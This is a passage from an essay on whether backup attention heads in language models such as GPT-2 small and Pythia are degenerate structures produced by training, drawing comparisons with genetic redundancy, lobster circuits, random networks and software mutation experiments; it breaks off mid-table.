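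Dormancy isn't good evidence of a structural difference either. A building's spare water pump can sit idle until the pressure drops and still be identical to the main pump. Likewise, a backup head might be a near-copy of a name mover and lie dormant because it sits in a later layer, where the stream it receives already includes the name movers' output.

Rushing and Nanda's transplant experiment makes this a serious possibility. Backup heads began to copy names when given the name movers' usual input, so at least part of the difference between the two groups must come from their inputs. Some heads also contributed less when Rushing and Nanda added the heads' own output to their input, so an ordinary head moved to a later layer might contribute little there without having specially adapted to be a spare.

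But position can't explain every difference. Head 10.0, a name mover, and head 10.6, a backup, are both in layer 10, so they take the same residual stream as input on any sentence. If they were copies, they would contribute equally. But 10.6 adds only 0.07 to the margin in the intact model, while the three name movers together add 2.52. The weights of 10.0 and 10.6 must therefore differ in a way that affects what they do.

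After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the contribution of 10.6 rose to 0.21. Head 10.6 is in the same layer as 10.0, so it could only have been responding to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9. Normalisation is unlikely to account for a threefold increase. Head 10.6 seems to meet both parts of Edelman and Gally's definition, because it can do some of the same work as a name mover but behaves differently from one when the model runs normally. Its support is modest, at about a quarter of what an average name mover contributes.

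Wang and colleagues found similar evidence for other backups. Before the knockout, four of the eight attended to the names differently from the name movers. Some of this difference may again be due to their position, but heads that attend to different words are at least doing something different under normal conditions. The other four already behaved much like name movers and are harder to classify. They may be weaker versions of the same mechanism, in which case "redundant" would describe them better, even though no two of them are exactly alike.

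This suggests that the distinction between copies and different structures is partly a matter of degree. Paclet and Duprat similarly expect the balance between redundancy and degeneracy to vary continuously in the nervous system. They also argue that the answer depends on the test. For example, neurons in the crab's gut can produce the same chewing rhythm through two different mechanisms. A hormone made the two versions of the rhythm diverge, but a signal from a sensory neuron affected both in much the same way, so a researcher who tried only the sensory signal would have found no difference between them.

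The obvious way to change conditions for attention heads is to give them different text. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads copy names in ordinary text as well as in the artificial sentences, so their ability isn't limited to one task. This doesn't show whether they copy the same names as the name movers in the same passages, or whether the two groups also have separate jobs. If name movers and backups behaved the same on every passage when given the same input, they would be redundant for practical purposes. It would be strong evidence of degeneracy if they behaved the same on sentences about Mary and John but differently on lists, dialogue or computer code. No one seems to have made this comparison systematically.

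A difference can go unnoticed for a long time if the tests aren't varied enough. Paclet and Duprat recall that in 1944, cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, appeared to have no effect on behaviour. Researchers discovered the deficits in 1962, when they tested each half separately.

An MLP layer that took over the job of a missing attention head could hardly be a copy of it, because the two are different types of component. This could have happened in Gupta and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 XL. The 0.51 points that might have come from backups include the contributions of MLP layers, but the researchers did not separate these from the heads' contributions. The MLP neurons that Rushing and Nanda examined are poor candidates for this kind of backup, because before the ablation they had mostly been lowering the right token's score.

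For most other models, the evidence does not show whether the backups are copies or different structures. McGrath and colleagues showed that one attention layer can contribute more after another is removed, but each layer contains many heads, and any of them might resemble the missing ones. The 34 heads that respond in the largest Pythia model could be near-copies, degenerate alternatives or a mixture. So far, only a few heads in GPT-2 small can reasonably be called degenerate in the full sense, and even these have passed only part of the test on other text.

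## Did training produce the backups because they help, or as a side effect?

Self-repair surprised McGrath and colleagues because language models don't lose attention heads in ordinary use, so protecting against that loss "appears to be a waste of parameters". Ordinary training doesn't remove heads either, so it is hard to see how it could have rewarded having backups.

Gong and colleagues constructed a small example in which the score is q + (1 − q) × b, where q represents the name movers and b the backup. As long as the name movers work, the slope with respect to b is zero. Gradient descent changes a weight only if its slope is not zero, so it would neither build nor maintain this backup.

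Training might even erase the backup. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes one part in 10,000, a weight with zero loss gradient falls to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps and to less than 1% after 50,000.

Real backups such as head 10.6 in GPT-2 small contribute a little while the name movers work, so training favors them somewhat. But it may favor them as weak name movers rather than for their ability to take over when the name movers fail.

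### Selection for and selection of

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a property from selection *of* the things that have it. He described a toy with holes that only the smallest balls can fall through. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects for smallness, because colour makes no difference to whether a ball gets through.

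Training may have strengthened an attention head because it compensates when other heads fail. Compensating would then be the head's function, in the sense that it explains why the head is there. Or training may have strengthened the head for some other reason, and it compensates only as a side effect, just as firefighters can pump water from a hotel's swimming pool even though the hotel built it for guests.

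An ablation experiment can show that one component compensates when another is removed, but not whether training produced it because it compensates. Similarly, a fire engine can draw water from a swimming pool whatever the pool was built for. To find out whether compensating is the component's function, researchers need evidence about how it arose.

### The same puzzle in genetics

Selection doesn't protect an entirely spare part from mutation, a problem geneticists faced long before anyone ablated a language model. *Evolution of genetic redundancy* (1997) describes redundant genes as apparently widespread in higher organisms, but also as a problem for theory. The same problem arose for Edelman and Gally's argument.

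A spare gene can survive if the main gene fails often enough for reasons other than mutation. Suppose that accidents during development disable the main gene in a fraction e of individuals, and that these individuals die unless they have a working spare. Mutation disables the spare in a fraction u of offspring. In a large population where each individual has one parent, the losses and the deaths come into balance when

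share of the population with a working spare = 1 − u/e

provided that e is larger than u. If u is one in 100,000 and e is one in 1,000, then 99% of the population keeps the spare. If accidents are rarer than mutations, the spare disappears.

Population geneticists have found two other conditions that preserve an overlap. The spare may have a second job, which is the fix suggested earlier for Edelman and Gally's argument. Alternatively, the less efficient of two genes may mutate less often, so that selection keeps one for its efficiency and the other for its reliability. Neither condition protects two genes that are alike in every respect.

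Wagner (1997), in *Redundant Gene Functions and Natural Selection*, identified a further benefit that appears only in the next generation. Individuals with redundant genes have fewer offspring harmed by mutations. Wagner calculated that the resulting selection would substantially slow the decay of redundancy, even in small populations.

Robustness to mutation doesn't have to come from spare genes, however. In 2000 Andreas Wagner used yeast data to compare two explanations for it, duplicate genes and interactions among unrelated genes. If duplicates were the main cause, deleting a gene should do less harm when the genome contains a close duplicate. The data did not fit this, and he concluded that the interactions mattered more. Whitacre cites his later work for the same view, under the name "distributed robustness". Something similar may be true of GPT-2 small. About half of the heads' combined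 gain after the loss of the name movers came from heads outside the list of documented backups.

### Three explanations of robustness

Biologists group the possible origins of genetic robustness into three kinds. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) calls them adaptive, congruent and intrinsic.

On the adaptive account, selection directly favours robustness to mutation. *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome* argues for this from the activity of yeast genes. Such selection works best when mutations are frequent. Suppose a fast-growing variant has ten offspring and a robust one has eight. If mutations disable half of the fast variant's offspring but only a quarter of the robust variant's, the fast variant has five survivors and the robust variant has six. If mutations are rare, nearly all the offspring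 survive and the fast variant has more. Biologists call the robust variant's success "survival of the flattest", and *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness* lists strong selection and high mutation rates among the conditions for it.

The congruent account treats robustness to mutation as a by-product of robustness to the environment. For example, a protein that stays folded in the heat may also stay folded when a mutation weakens it. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* describes an experiment in which a virus that infects bacteria evolved under fluctuating temperatures. The viruses that came to tolerate heat better also suffered less from random mutations. In the turnip virus, a strain adapted to a single host plant was less robust than its ancestor to both mutation and environmental change.

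The link does not seem to hold everywhere. If the congruent account were right, bacteria that can live on more kinds of carbon source should also survive more losses of function. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* tested this with computer models of the metabolism of more than 450 strains, and found that the range of carbon sources a strain can live on does not explain how well it survives such losses.

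According to the intrinsic account, robustness is a property of complex networks, and selection did not need to produce it. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* gives the example of a protein network in which a few proteins have many connections and most have few. Losing a protein usually does little harm, because most proteins affect few others. The idea that buffering evolved to control the effects of mutations is highly contested, according to the same review.

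### What could reward a backup in a language model?

The formula for the score suggests where each kind of explanation could apply to a language model. On a training example where the name movers fail, q is 0 and the slope with respect to b is 1. On all other examples it is zero. Averaged over training,

slope with respect to the backup = share of training examples on which the main heads fail

If they fail on 2% of examples, the slope is 0.02. Like the spare gene, the backup survives if failures are common enough to outweigh its decay. The accounts differ on what these failures are and whether a backup needs them.

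| Account | When the backup would help during training | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | When dropout or a damaging update disables the main heads | More backups in models whose parts fail more often during training |
| Congruent | When the main heads mishandle an unusual text | Backups that do the job in the undamaged model on such texts |
| Intrinsic | It need not help as a backup | Compensation without any failures, from parts that are useful for other reasons |

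Only the adaptive account involves selection for the ability to compensate for lost parts. On the congruent account, a backup's function is to take over on texts where the main heads fail. It also compensates for an ablation because a missing name mover and a mistaken one may affect a later head's input in much the same way.

### Parts that fail during training

Dropout would cause the failures that the adaptive account requires. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) lists the rates that earlier models used, including 10% for GPT-2. If dropout acts on attention weights, as it often does, a 10% rate would cut any one name mover off from "Mary" in one sentence out of ten, but all three at once in only one out of a thousand. Training would therefore reward a head much more for covering the loss of one name mover than the loss of all three.

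Removing parts of a network during training makes it better at working without them. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) describes LayerDrop, a method that skips whole layers at random during training. A higher skipping rate gave better results for models that would later have many layers deleted. This doesn't show that ordinary models come to tolerate missing parts in the same way.

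Dropout can't be necessary for backups, since McGrath and colleagues' model repaired itself without it, but it may produce more of them. Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with and without dropout, and then tried to edit facts it had learned. One editing method, which adjusts the model's weights, succeeded more often on the models trained without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout causes a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit can miss some of them.

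But they did not look for the copies, and a second editing method worked equally well on both kinds of model. Dropout also made the models worse at their main task. Developers now often leave it out because a large model usually sees each text only once and has little chance to memorise it.

Liu and colleagues also trained and released Pythia models of two sizes with dropout rates of 0%, 10% and 30%. Removing the name movers from each model and comparing the backups would test much more directly whether dropout produces backups, but no one seems to have tried this.

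### Natural dropout

To explain self-repair in a model trained without dropout, McGrath and colleagues suggested that training might sometimes break a component by accident, so a network that could work without that component would do better. They called this "natural dropout" and stressed that it was a conjecture.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found changes during training that look something like it. Each Pythia model has 154 saved copies from different stages of training, so they could follow individual heads over 300 billion tokens. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role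 towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was taking it up.

The model's performance and method both stayed stable through these changes. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's success on the sentences about Mary and John depended on name movers and copy-suppressing heads, whichever heads filled those roles at the time. The share stayed above 70% and did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Tigges and colleagues thought self-repair might help keep performance stable, but did not test this.

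Heads do therefore stop performing their functions during ordinary training. An update might damage head 4.6 first, after which other heads take over, as in natural dropout. Or the other heads might improve first, leaving head 4.6 with so little effect on the loss that training no longer maintains it. The saved copies are about 2 billion tokens apart for most of training, so a quick change between two of them could look the same in either case.

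Natural dropout also needs a mechanism that would produce backups. Natural selection favors Wagner's spare genes because it acts on many families, and those with spares leave more healthy descendants. A single training run has only one network, and the gradient depends on how that network performs now, not on what might break later. If a name mover failed, the gradient for other heads that can copy names would grow, and training would strengthen them. If the name mover then recovered, those heads might remain as backups, even though training had strengthened them to do the main job and not to guard against a later failure.

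A harmful update can disable a part and its backup together. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) deliberately broke the name movers in GPT-2 small by training it further on sentences that ended with a random name instead of the right one. The name movers lost their ability to copy the right name, and the backup heads were damaged too. This was a harsh test, because the new data penalised any head that supplied the right name, whereas an accidental failure would be more selective.

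If natural dropout were the main cause of backups, backups should also be most common where heads change roles most often. Tigges and colleagues found that the set of parts doing a task tended to be more stable in larger models. Yet Gupta and colleagues' clearest evidence of backup heads came from the largest Pythia model, while the smallest one they tested recovered mainly because its suppressing heads subtracted less. This is only weak evidence against natural dropout, because the two studies covered different ranges of model sizes and larger models have more heads that could serve as backups.

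### Texts that defeat the main heads

Training text from many sources includes many difficult inputs, such as a misspelled name or a name in a list without the usual cues. If the name movers fail on such text, a head that can find the name another way lowers the loss immediately, even when no part of the model is damaged.

This would explain why training keeps a head that contributes little to simple sentences about Mary and John. It also fits Rushing and Nanda's finding that the backup heads copy names in ordinary text. But a head that was useful for some unrelated reason could also copy names in ordinary text. To support the congruent account in particular, researchers would have to show that the backups contribute most on texts where the name movers do badly.

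*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, describes an experiment that could form part of such a test. The researchers corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the input and disrupted four, six or all eight of the attention heads in one layer by making each disrupted head spread its attention evenly over the words so far. This can show which heads a model needs to cope with corrupted text. A test of the congruent account would also need to check whether the same heads compensate when researchers remove other heads from a model reading clean text. The biological evidence on this point is mixed, so they could easily turn out not to.

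### Several heads learning the same job

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, came closest to watching overlap develop. They trained a small transformer, with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, on a matching task. The network received two labelled handwritten characters, then a third that matched one of them, and had to give the matching character's label. The labels changed at random between examples, so the network could not memorise them and had to copy the right one from its input.

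One induction head would have been enough for the task, but all eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. The network was right about 98% of the time with only the strongest head switched on, and also with the strongest switched off and the other seven on. Singh and colleagues trained the network without dropout or any similar technique.

Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights once for each second-layer head, with the other second-layer heads switched off from the beginning. Every head could learn the task on its own, but more slowly than the full set. They concluded that the network may use its extra heads to learn faster, even though it doesn't need them to do the task.

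A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two heads contribute amounts a and b to an output that should be 1, and the loss is half the square of the remaining error, 1 − a − b. The slope is then the same for both heads, so each step raises a and b by the same amount until the error is gone:

| | Head A | Head B | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
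| After training | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |

With small steps, the two heads together reduce the error twice as fast as either would alone. Once the error reaches zero, the slopes are zero too, so training stops changing the heads. If removing head A leaves 0.45, the network still gives the right answer as long as that is enough for the right label to score highest.

Each head grew because it reduced the error that remained at the time. In Sober's terms, training selected for reducing the error, and two overlapping heads were the result. The possibility that one head might fail did not cause the other to grow. Training assigned credit quite precisely in this case, since the slope for each head correctly gives the effect of a small change to that head. The heads overlap because both can correct the same error.

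The real heads interacted in a more complicated way than this. Head 1 was the third slowest of the eight when trained alone, but the second to emerge when all eight trained together. Singh and colleagues suggest that the strongest head may have helped it learn sooner.

These heads differ from the backup heads in GPT-2 small. They sit in the same layer, so none can respond when another is removed, and they all contribute in the intact network. They also perform the same operation, which makes them look more redundant than degenerate. But the experiment shows that training can produce spare capacity without any failures to guard against, which we would not expect from the adaptive account.

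### Compensation that was there all along

A later head that reads the output of earlier heads could become a backup in much the same way. If the iterative inference hypothesis is right, training rewards later parts of the network for correcting the estimate they receive from earlier parts. The head would then compensate for an ablation by making the same kind of correction it learned to make while the network was intact.

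Ahmad and colleagues have the best evidence for this kind of explanation, although mostly for parts that oppose the right answer rather than supply it. They argue that compensation comes from connections that are already active. If so, the weights alone should predict which parts will respond most. For each later part, they measured how closely the directions it reads from the residual stream matched the direction in which the core neuron writes. Parts with a closer match tended to respond more strongly when the researchers changed the core signal. The rank correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the parts identically.

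The match predicted how much a part contributed in the undamaged model about as well as it predicted the response. This limits what the correlation can show about compensation in particular, but we would expect it if the same connections produce both the contribution and the response. Training could shape these connections on every example where they affected the output, without anything being removed.

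This robustness depends on training, so it is not intrinsic in the strictest sense. Training produced the corrections between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in OLMo 7B, for instance, but not necessarily as protection against missing layers.

### Self-repair as a model learns

Chhabra and colleagues measured how self-repair changed as they continued to train GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences like the one about Mary and John, for up to 100 passes through the data. At intervals they ablated head 9.9, one of the three name movers, and measured how much of its contribution the rest of the model made up. The amount rose steadily until the trend abruptly changed. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads were responsible, but say this needs further investigation.

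The repair may have grown simply because the heads' contributions did. The right name's average margin rose from about 3.6 before this extra training to 11.6 after three passes and 26.8 after 100, and the individual heads' outputs also grew stronger. Suppose a head contributes 1 point and the model makes up 0.4 of it when the head is removed. If training triples every contribution, the repair rises to 1.2 points but is still 40% of what the head contributes. Chhabra and colleagues measured the repair in points, so an increase doesn't show that the model became better at repairing itself. The heads that suppress the right name also grew stronger, which would leave more suppression to release when a name mover was removed.

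Head 10.10, one of the documented backups, became a name mover, so training evidently did not preserve it as a backup. Its contribution to the right name rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three passes, and it came to attend to the names much as the original name movers did. The head could already help raise the right name's score, and a higher score reduced the loss.

The evidence so far suggests that the backups are a side effect. Training can produce overlapping heads without dropout, the compensating parts are often active before any damage, and no experiment has shown that ordinary training strengthens a part because it covers for failures. But the best evidence for overlap comes from a very small network, and the best evidence that compensating parts are already active comes mainly from parts that push the output away from the right answer. Neither finding explains how a head like 10.6 came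 to copy names differently from the name movers and to contribute so little while they work.

Tigges and colleagues tracked which heads performed each job during training, but did not remove the name movers at each stage to see which other heads could replace them. Running that test on the saved Pythia models would help decide between the explanations. If the backups learned to copy names at the same time as the name movers, they probably began as competitors for the same job. If they learned to only after a name mover had failed, natural dropout would be much more plausible.

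## Does degeneracy appear where nothing was selected?

How strongly degeneracy supports selection depends on how much less often other processes produce it.

Suppose 100 systems arose by selection and 100 arose in other ways, and that 95 of the first group and 90 of the second are degenerate. Of the 185 degenerate systems, 95 arose by selection, so the chance that a degenerate system picked at random arose by selection is 95/185, or about 51%. That is barely more than the 50% chance for a system picked from all 200. If only 10 systems in the second group were degenerate, the chance would be 95/105, or about 90%.

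The general rule is

new odds of selection = old odds × (probability of degeneracy with selection ÷ probability of degeneracy without it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, in the first case and 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, in the second. The probability of degeneracy under selection is 0.95 in both, so we could not tell which case we are in even if we proved that selection leads to degeneracy. We would also need to know how common degeneracy is in systems without a history of selection.

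In the first case, finding that a system is *not* degenerate would be more informative. Only 5 selected systems and 10 unselected ones lack degeneracy, so the chance that the system was selected would fall from 50% to 33%.

### Millions of circuits for one rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied a small circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of lobsters and other crustaceans. Its neurons fire in bursts, in a fixed order that repeats every second or two. Their computer model had three neurons and seven connections. They prepared five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, and gave each connection five or six possible strengths. They then simulated every combination:

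5^6 × 6^4 = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits produced the bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues took 15 measures of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, from recordings of 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if it fell within the normal range on all 15, and 452,516 circuits (2.2%) did. The passing circuits included every possible combination of the model neurons. Six of the seven connections appeared at every strength tested, from zero to the maximum, while the seventh was almost always weak.

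Nothing evolved or learned in this experiment. Prinz and colleagues listed the possible settings and checked which ones worked, so the variety came from how the rhythm depends on the settings. Stricter tests only reduced the variety. A real lobster's circuit must also work when various chemicals alter its neurons, and they note that this requirement could narrow the range further. Selection for this rhythm would therefore start with many solutions and remove some of them.

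The 2.2% is probably higher than it would be for completely arbitrary settings, because Prinz and colleagues picked model neurons that behaved like the real ones from a database of almost 1.7 million. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show that real circuits vary this much. But the likelihood argument requires only an unselected system with many solutions, whether or not real lobsters use them.

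Artificially evolved circuits vary widely, as unselected ones do. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of evolved circuits that produce the same rhythm with similar timing. Seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. The sample was small and the model neurons were of a different kind from those in the other study, so the two studies can't show whether evolved circuits vary more or less than unselected ones.

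All of this is solution degeneracy, so it doesn't show that any one circuit contains a backup. Six of the connections are missing from some working circuits, but cutting one of them in a particular circuit might stop the rhythm unless other settings changed too. Prinz and colleagues add that a seemingly unnecessary connection may still steady the rhythm when individual neurons are chaotic, though none of their model neurons were.

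### Random Boolean networks

Random Boolean networks provide a more direct test, because researchers can measure overlap among the parts of a single network. Each node is on or off, and a simple logical rule such as AND or exclusive-or sets its next state from the states of other nodes. Kocaoglu and Alexander generated networks of ten nodes with random rules and connections. They treated five randomly chosen nodes as the output and applied the degeneracy measure of Tononi, Sporns and Edelman.

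The average score was above zero. But it was also above zero with every connection cut, when no node could compensate for another, so a positive score isn't enough to show degeneracy. The difference between the intact and disconnected networks is more informative. After a correction for nodes that never changed state, the score was lowest when no connections remained, so random wiring does seem to produce some overlap.

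Exact copies also score above zero, and one of the rules Kocaoglu and Alexander used copies another node's state, so it is unclear how much of this overlap is degeneracy. Some individual networks scored below zero, as a perfect backup would, but they didn't necessarily contain backups.

### One function, many internal arrangements

For some artificial networks, mathematicians can describe every solution without simulating any of them. One example is the deep linear network, which only multiplies and adds. In a two-layer version, one set of weights turns the inputs into hidden values, and another turns the hidden values into the output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for all the weights with which such a network performs a task as well as possible.

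Suppose the task is to add two numbers, a and b. These three networks all do it, and the last two columns give the output for a = 2 and b = 3 after the removal of one hidden unit:

| First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output | First unit removed | Second unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | First + second | 3 | 2 |
| a + b | a − b | First only | 0 | 5 |
| a + b | a + b | Half of each | 2.5 | 2.5 |

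The intact networks all output 5, but they differ in their intermediate calculations and in how they respond to damage. The third has two copies that share the work. None of them has a structurally different backup.

Networks can solve the same task with very different hidden activity. Braun and colleagues found solutions in which the hidden values for a set of items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They then altered a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits so that its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still put every training image in the same class as before.

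The formulas for linear networks hold regardless of how a network got its weights. The variety of solutions follows from the algebra, so selection can't be its source. A selective process would only determine which solution a network ended up with.

Some kinds of selection would even reduce the variety. Braun and colleagues calculated how small random errors in the weights affect linear networks that perform a task equally well without them. The networks that tolerated the errors best were those in which the training data fixed how similar the hidden activity was for any two inputs. We would therefore expect selection for tolerance of faulty weights to produce networks that resemble one another more closely inside.

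Spare copies of neurons did not help either. Braun and colleagues duplicated hidden neurons in the digit networks and halved the outgoing weights, which left the output unchanged. Random errors in the weights degraded these networks faster than the originals. But these errors changed all the weights slightly. Copies might be more useful against an ablation, which removes one part completely.

### Random edits to human-written software

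Edelman and Gally expected engineered systems to lack the unplanned compensation found in living things. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues tested how 22 human-written programs respond to something like genetic mutation. They deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code at random, one edit at a time. They edited only code that the programs' tests ran, since changes elsewhere would not affect the results. Even so, 36.8% of the edited programs passed all their tests.

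Poor tests could explain some of these passes, but four simple sorting programs still passed after about 27% of the edits, even though their tests exercised every instruction.

Schulte and colleagues then examined 35 harmless edits to one of these programs by hand and confirmed that all 35 versions sorted correctly:

| Effect of the edit | Number |
|---|---|
| Different spacing in the output | 12 |
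| A change to internal values that didn't affect the result | 10 |
| Extra or repeated calculation | 6 |
| An equivalent or unnecessary check | 3 |
| Other | 4 |

Most of these edits were harmless because the program didn't depend on what they changed. Few, if any, seem to be cases where one part of the program took over another's function. The 36.8% therefore measures tolerance, as the proportion of harmless gene knockouts does, and degeneracy could account for very little of it.

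A second experiment did find compensation. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, made 5,000 randomly edited versions of each program that still passed the original tests, and checked whether any happened to fix a bug. Of the 55,000 versions, 207 did, and together they fixed 12 of the 55 bugs. In 88% of the fixes, the edit was nowhere near the bug and prevented its effects by changing another part of the program. But the random edit created this compensation, since the program with the bug had failed and so did not already contain a working backup.

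*Correctness Attraction* (2016) reports a disturbance closer to ablating an attention head. The researchers briefly changed a program's state while it was running, rather than editing its code, and compared its output with the correct one. The title refers to programs that reach the right answer despite the change.

A program can repair damage without a backup. A standard way to calculate the square root of 2 is to start with a guess, x, and repeatedly replace it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. If a fault changes the 1.5 to 3, the next guesses are 1.8333, 1.4621, 1.4150 and 1.4142. The program recovers because each step corrects whatever error it receives. The programmer needed that correction just to find the answer, and may never have thought about faults. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the later layers of a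 language model compensate for a missing head in much the same way.

Schulte and colleagues suggest that programs acquired their robustness through "inadvertent selection", because the designs and code in use today survived decades of editing and commercial competition. If so, software is not an example of a system without selection. They may be partly right, but they did not test this by comparing old code with newly written code. Much of the robustness also has a simpler explanation. Any task has many correct programs, so some random edits will turn one correct program into another. For example, a common sorting method splits a list in two and sorts each part, and the result is the same whichever part it sorts first.

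### Overlap through neutral evolution

Selection may operate in a population without favouring the overlap that develops there, as in Whitacre's route from duplicated genes to degenerate ones. Suppose a gene that does two jobs is duplicated by accident. Mutations then disable one job at a time in one copy or the other, and natural selection removes any individual whose two copies can no longer do both jobs between them.

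| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Lost | Working |
| Copy B | Working | Working |

Suppose copy A loses job 1 first. Selection then protects job 1 in copy B, because nothing else can do it. Either copy can still lose job 2 without harm. If copy A loses it, that copy is useless, leaving the organism with one working copy. If copy B loses it, each copy does one job and the organism needs both. When the two losses are equally likely, the copies divide the work half the time, though neither loss benefited the organism. This happens less often if some mutations disable a whole gene at once.

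Geneticists call this subfunctionalisation. By itself it removes overlap, since each job now has only one gene. But some overlap can survive if both jobs depend on the same ability. For instance, two copies of an enzyme might work in different tissues but carry out the same reaction. Selection then preserves the reaction in both copies, and either could do the other's job if it became active in the other tissue.

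*Robustness and complexity* (2023) explains how chance can also make a system more complicated, through a process called constructive neutral evolution. It begins with a mechanism that happens to hide the effects of certain mutations. For example, cells edit RNA, the working copy of a gene's message, and this editing can correct some errors copied from the DNA. Those errors are then harmless, so they accumulate over generations. Eventually the cell can't lose the editing, because all the hidden errors would take effect at once, but it may work no better than its ancestors did without editing.

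Similarly, a building can come to depend on a booster pump it didn't need at first. The pump keeps the pressure up, so nobody notices the pipes slowly filling with limescale. After some years, the taps run dry if anyone removes the pump.

The pump and the RNA editing both compensate for damage, but neither is a spare. Constructive neutral evolution is therefore better evidence for complexity arising without being useful than for degeneracy doing so. But the same paper describes how robustness lets the interactions in a network drift when several versions work equally well. Separate lineages could then come to perform the same function in different ways, without any of them gaining an advantage.

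These cases show that degeneracy can arise without selection favouring it. But in all of them selection still removes the individuals that fail, so they don't show that degeneracy can arise with no selection at all.

### Is there more of it, or a different kind, where selection acts?

Solution degeneracy is common enough without selection that it seems much closer to the first of the two cases, where the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The probability of finding structurally different backups inside a single system without selection is much less certain. Random Boolean networks have some internal overlap, but it may be mostly copies, and the software experiments found little existing compensation. If that probability were 0.5, finding such backups would raise belief in selection from 50% to about 66%.

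A selectionist can reply that selected systems stand out for how much degeneracy they have, not for having any at all. This is reasonable, since a large amount could be much less likely without selection even if a small amount is nearly certain.

Another experiment by Schulte and colleagues offers some support. They edited a sorting program at random, kept 100 versions that still passed the tests, and repeated the process on those versions for 250 rounds. The later versions tolerated more edits than the original. A version that survives 40% of edits leaves twice as many descendants as one that survives 20%, so tolerant versions become more common even though all the versions sort equally well. Some of the gain came from useless extra code, but a small gain remained when the researchers kept the programs from growing. A paper cited in *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness* (2023)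 also concludes that evolution enhances robustness to mutation.

These results compare selected systems with a baseline, but they concern robustness, which has other sources besides degeneracy. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. Schulte and colleagues tested standard sorting methods in different programming languages, and the programs tolerated an average of 18.6% of edits in OCaml and 39.5% in C++. The task was the same, so the difference came from the language and its compiler. A fair comparison would need selected and unselected systems made of the same kinds of parts, and a measure that distinguishes backups from copies and from parts that do nothing. Neither of the other studies makes this comparison, because Prinz and colleagues did not look for backups, and Kocaoglu and Alexander had no selected networks.

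Edelman and Gally could also argue that degeneracy occurs at many levels. Their 22 examples would raise belief in selection from 50% to about 77% if each were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. But the examples are not independent. If complex systems tend to be degenerate whatever their origin, we should expect degeneracy at most levels of a living thing, and finding it at one level makes finding it at others less surprising. Edelman and Gally also collected examples of degeneracy rather than sampling biological systems at random and counting how many had it.

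The last version of the reply is that selected degeneracy is more adaptable, because its parts can take on new roles when conditions change. But the degenerate systems in Whitacre's simulations were adaptable without having been selected for it. Whitacre also cites Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, who found that when they increased degeneracy in model neural networks, complexity (a combination of specialised parts and coordination between them) always rose sharply too. That relationship could hold whatever process produced the degeneracy and complexity.

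To test this reply, researchers could take selected and unselected systems whose parts overlap equally, change the task, and see which adapt faster. If the selected systems adapted faster, that would be better evidence of selection than the overlap itself.

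## Is gradient descent selection in the sense the argument needs?

Edelman and Gally expected selection to preserve overlapping parts because it acts on whole organisms and doesn't separate the contributions of their parts. Gradient descent appears to have no such limit. It relies on backpropagation, which starts with the loss and works backwards, using the slopes for each layer to calculate those for the layer before. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, even in a model with billions of them. If selection produces degeneracy because it cannot assign credit to individual parts, any degeneracy that gradient descent produces should have a different cause.

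That difference between the two processes is real, but it may matter less for degeneracy than the argument implies. Suppose a breeder chose which mice to keep and could measure how much heat each gene network produced. The breeder would still have no reason to remove a spare network unless it made the mice need more food. Overlap can survive because nothing penalises it, even when there is good information about each part.

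### Two weights and two ways of training

A network with only two weights makes the comparison easier. Its output is

output = (w1 + w2) × x

and the right answer is x, so any two weights that add up to 1 are perfect. The weights start at 0.1 and 0. As in the earlier calculation with two heads, gradient descent raises both equally and ends at (0.55, 0.45).

Now suppose that a program instead adds a small random number to each weight and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Its first three attempts might be these:

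| Change to w1 and w2 | Weights if kept | Sum | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
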